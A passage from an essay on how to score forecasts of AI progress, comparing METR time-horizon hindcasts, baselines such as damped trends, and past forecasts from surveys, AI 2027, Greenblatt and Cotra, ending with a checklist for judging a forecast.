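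Intervals need a separate check. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals, about eight results in ten should fall inside them. Ten forecasts are a weak test, since about 12% of the time even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have six or fewer results fall inside. Forecasters can also cheat to reach 80% by making eight intervals very wide and two very narrow.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One such rule for an 80% interval takes the interval's width and, if the result falls outside, adds ten times the distance by which it missed. Lower scores are better. Suppose the result is 320 minutes, and widths and distances are measured in doublings. An interval of 100 to 400 minutes contains the result, is two doublings wide, and scores 2.0. An interval of 200 to 300 is much narrower and just misses, so it scores 1.5. An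 interval of 100 to 200 misses by more and scores 7.8. A narrow interval that just misses can therefore score better than a wide one that contains the result, but a narrow interval that is far off scores much worse.

Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules in their test on left-out tasks, but a method can pass that test and still forecast later models badly.

### Three baselines

A forecasting method's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a baseline, a method that takes no skill. The simplest baseline predicts no change. The second continues the last trend at the same pace. The third is a damped trend, in which growth continues but gradually slows.

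Damped trends are well regarded largely because of their results in the Makridakis forecasting competitions. The organizers give entrants thousands of data series, mostly from business and economics, and hold back the end of each one for scoring. The first competition, published in 1982, had 1,001 series, and the fourth, in 2018, had 100,000. Simple methods repeatedly did about as well as elaborate ones, and the damped trend was among the hardest to beat. In 2018 the organizers' benchmark was an average of three simple methods, one of them damped. Only 17 methods matched or beat it, and none of the six that relied purely on machine learning did. The winner combined a simple statistical method with a neural network.

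If growth last month was *g* doublings and each month's growth is φ times the previous month's, the forecast for *k* months ahead adds:

*g*(φ + φ² + … + φᵏ)

With a doubling every four months, *g* is 0.25 doublings per month. If φ is 0.95, growth over the next nine months is about 1.75 doublings instead of 2.25. However far ahead the forecast goes, total growth never exceeds 4.75 doublings, or 27-fold. Business trends often fade, which helps explain the method's success. AI trends may behave differently, but anyone who rejects damping should be able to show that past forecasts would have been more accurate without it.

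### One hindcast from three starting points

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures. Suppose a forecaster wanted to know the best model's horizon 273 days later, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. METR's record since 2019 suggested a doubling time of seven months, and its newest models suggested about four. Those allow 1.28 and 2.24 doublings:

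60 × 2^1.28 ≈ 146 minutes

60 × 2^2.24 ≈ 283 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The four-month forecast was 0.2 doublings too low. The seven-month forecast was 1.1 doublings too low, which put it just below the interval.

Using the figures METR had before it revised its tasks makes little difference. Starting from 56 minutes, the forecasts are 136 and 264 minutes, and the result was 289 minutes. Moving the starting date matters much more. The next table gives errors in doublings for three forecasts of the same result. The damped forecast starts from the four-month pace and reduces growth by 5% each month.

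| Starting model | Horizon | Days ahead | No change | Seven months | Four months | Damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 273 | −2.4 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 222 | −1.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 109 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Average size of error | | | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

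The seven-month pace did slightly better than the four-month pace when starting from o3 or GPT-5. Across all three starting points, the four-month pace and its damped version were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than assuming no change. The three tests are not independent, because an error in the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would affect them all. METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting program also lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). METR's later figure for Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes.

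The starting measurement is just as uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of METR's interval, doubling every seven months gives a forecast of 258 minutes and doubling every four months gives 500, so the slower pace would have been the better choice.

Even with perfect measurements, the hindcast would show only how fast horizons grew between February and November 2025, not whether the causes of that growth will continue. A forecaster in early 2026 could reasonably expect the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted.

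The next result also favoured the faster rate. Starting from 293 minutes in November 2025, the slower and faster rates give 7.6 and 10.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Both forecasts were too low, by about 1.1 and 0.6 doublings. The faster rate has now done better twice, but the two results cover barely a year and come from the same set of tasks.

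### Early forecasts that were too slow

Published forecasts are a better test than hindcasts in one respect, because their authors couldn't have known the result. Several of the best-known early forecasts badly underestimated AI progress.

The AI experts in Robin Hanson's survey typically said that their subfield had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. At that rate, human-level AI would arrive 200 to 400 years after the starting point. This forecast extends a straight line through two points, and the distance between them is measured only by the experts' own judgment. Answers to similar questions in a 2016 survey implied only about 36 years.

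The straight line is also implausible in itself. Computing power for AI had grown roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years the experts had in mind. If each such period covers only 5% of the way, the remaining 95% takes another 19 periods, and growth at the past rate would multiply computing power by 10⁵⁷ over that time. That is physically impossible, so the past rate of progress can't continue for centuries as the method assumes. If progress depends on the logarithm of computing power, the years that matter are those when computing power grows fastest, even if they are few.

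In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%. They also expected more than 50% by 2025, which startled Steinhardt. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of that forecast. In log-odds, the forecasters had predicted about a quarter of the first year's gain.

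Part of the forecasting error came from how Minerva was tested. It scored 50.3% by answering each problem many times and submitting the most common answer. With one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast. The benchmark was also only a few months old, so the forecasters had no series of past scores to extrapolate and had to guess how hard the problems were for AI. However, they somewhat overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist deliberate deception.

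The Forecasting Research Institute had similar results with a 2022 tournament of experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on political and economic questions. When it scored their near-term forecasts in 2025, both groups had underestimated AI. On four questions about AI's results in mathematics and language, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about some climate technologies, so a general distrust of new technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

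The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have done much better, scoring 0.25. One event can't show that either group was unreasonable, because events with a probability of 8.6% do happen, but four similar surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

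### A survey with errors in both directions

Forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted that year's results, mostly around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress. The last column below shows the forecast gain as a percentage of the actual gain. A figure under 100% means they underestimated the gain.

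| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
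| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | about 890% |

The starting values for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified include the results of o3, which OpenAI announced while forecasters were still submitting their answers. The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified even if the starting value is 55%, the figure from before o3.

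Some forecasters had argued that scores climb quickly in the steep part of an S-curve and soon approach the top. Epoch AI finds this argument reasonable and is puzzled that it failed. In Epoch AI's own tests, 87% of the benchmark's problems had been solved by at least one model. To match the forecast, a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all those models combined. Claude Mythos Preview passed 88% by April 2026, so the forecast was about four months early. On RE-Bench, a few people predicted scores above the estimated maximum of about 1.8.

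For Cybench, few forecasters who explained their reasoning had extrapolated earlier scores. Some thought the tasks were hard, and many expected companies to keep quiet about their models' hacking skills. For revenue, the starting figure was out of date, because the companies had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many forecasters also assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, but it grew 4.8 times from the corrected figure.

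The no-change baseline was more accurate than the forecasters on public concern. On software repairs, which was more accurate depends on the scale. The forecast was off by 7 percentage points and the baseline by 9, but the baseline was slightly closer in log-odds. Forecasters should therefore agree on the scale before they see the results.

Some public forecasting records can't be scored this way. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a probability for each prediction or a baseline, readers can't tell whether this 48% hit rate is good, because it could be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones.

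### AI 2027 against events

The scenario *AI 2027* made unusually precise predictions in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, finds that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. This figure gives each category equal weight so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, doesn't dominate. Because computing power grew mostly as predicted, a simple average of the individual predictions is higher, at 75%, and their median is 84%.

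Their clearest overshoot was again on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which of two curves is compared with the data. METR's 80% horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which contained an error and was steeper. The project's best-known graph therefore showed growth that was too fast, although the model behind it did well for its first nine months.

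The next test comes in less than four weeks, at the end of 2026, when the central trajectory puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured directly is 4 hours. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which uses Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Even that generous estimate is nearly two doublings short of 120 hours.

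AI 2027 may have been too cautious about the speed of AI research. thezvi places METR's findings about Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. A scenario with many parts can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another, so people who say reality is "tracking AI 2027" need to specify which measure they mean.

### Revisions after a single result

METR's own projection of March 2025 can also be checked early. Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month doubling trend and expected AI to complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability between late 2028 and early 2031. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of less than 4 hours for April 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours by then. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from there, it would reach a working month in spring 2028, before the projected range begins.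 The projection made sound use of six years of data, but it looks likely to be too slow.

Other forecasters changed their estimates as results came in. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought at the start of 2025 that time horizons could plausibly reach 8 hours by August if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings lower. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

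The forecast doubling time of 170 days was slower than the 135 days Greenblatt had calculated for 2025 up to then, because o3 might have been a one-time jump, with more ordinary growth since. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks, this rate gives 9.6 hours for April 2026. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about 0.7 doublings higher, though 9.6 hours is inside its interval. The fast scenario for August 2025 overshot badly, and the more cautious forecast that replaced it has been somewhat too slow. According to thezvi, Greenblatt also expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated 1.9 times for Anthropic, not all of it due to AI.

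Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, revised a forecast in the other direction. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 60% interval of roughly 15 to 40 hours. On 5 March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer very plausible for AI to fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December, and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

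This revision more than quadrupled the forecast because of one very imprecise result, though Cotra had other evidence. AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler from precise instructions, tasks that would take people weeks or months. Later evidence supports raising the forecast. If Claude Mythos Preview really had a horizon of 16 hours in April, a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year would mean that growth had slowed to a doubling every 15 months. If the horizon continued to double every 131 days, it would reach about 66 hours by then. Reaching 100 hours would require a doubling every 101 days.

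But METR may be unable to tell which forecast was closer, because its chart is unreliable above 16 hours and Kinniment and colleagues used different tasks for the November update. Cotra foresaw this problem, suggesting that time horizons might lose their meaning at such lengths because people can split most month-long projects into shorter pieces. AI can improve so much that a forecast of its progress becomes impossible to score.

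### What went wrong, and how often

Here are the main errors in one place, with the likeliest cause of each.

| Forecast | Direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's centuries to human-level AI | Too slow | Method: a straight line on a scale of impressions |
| MATH scores for 2022 | Too slow | Method: no earlier series. Measurement: many attempts per problem |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AI questions | Too slow | Method: judgment gave too little weight to rapid gains |
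| METR's seven-month trend | Too slow so far | Method: the pace changed |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Too fast | Method: expected the last fifth of the tasks to fall quickly |
| *AI 2027*'s published horizon curve | Too fast | An error in the graph |
| An 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | Too fast | Method: expected a jump from a known cause |
| Cotra's 24 hours for the end of 2026 | Probably too slow | Method: gave the recent pace little weight. Measurement: the tasks ran out |

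More of these forecasts were too slow than too fast, but this is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems. METR's trend, Greenblatt's revision and Cotra's January forecast all missed the same change in the pace of progress, so they are closer to one error than to three independent ones.

The largest underestimates came from people who had no repeated measurements, or who relied on an impression of how hard a task seemed. Forecasters with a measured series usually erred by much less, often by less than one doubling on forecasts a year ahead. Most overestimates came from adding something to the measured trend, such as an expected jump from reinforcement learning or a rapid climb to the top of a benchmark. Such additions can be right, as Cotra's March revision probably was, but they need separate evidence. Multiplying every forecast by a fixed factor to correct for past caution would have made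 the SWE-bench forecasts worse.

### A checklist for someone else's forecast

The table applies ten questions to the forecast that runs from arithmetic in 2022 to software in 2026.

| Question | A good answer | The arithmetic-to-software forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What will count as success, and by when? | A named result, a date and someone to measure it | Nothing specific |
| Did both dates test the same ability? | The same tasks, tools and number of attempts | No. AI could already write short programs in 2021 |
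| What is the scale? | A unit whose steps mean something over the whole range | There is none |
| Who chose the points? | A rule set in advance, covering several years | The forecaster, for contrast |
| How large is the error? | An interval that allows for scatter as well as slope | Two points can't supply one |
| Which other curves fit? | At least one slower and one faster, each with a probability | All of them |
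| What drives the trend? | Separate causes, and how long each can last | The comparison contains no causes |
| Does it apply to the work in question? | Results from that work, at the reliability it needs | It moves from software to other professions without any |
| How has the method done before? | Hindcasts that beat no change and a damped trend | No test is possible without a series |
| What would change the forecast? | A result that would lower it and one that would raise it | Nothing stated |

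A "no" to the second question is enough to reject the forecast, because a better curve or a wider interval can't make two different abilities the same. A missing interval is easier to fix, since a reader can often estimate one from similar data.

Shumer's essay also uses METR's trend, which does much better on the first six questions, though not on the step to other professions. The essay claimed that whatever half worked in February 2026 would almost certainly work near perfectly six months later, and that date has now passed. On METR's figures, AI normally takes 9 to 11 months to go from 50% success to even 80%. The forecast that AI will work alone for days can be checked in February 2027. To score it fairly, someone needs to decide before then which tasks will count and how often the AI has to succeed.
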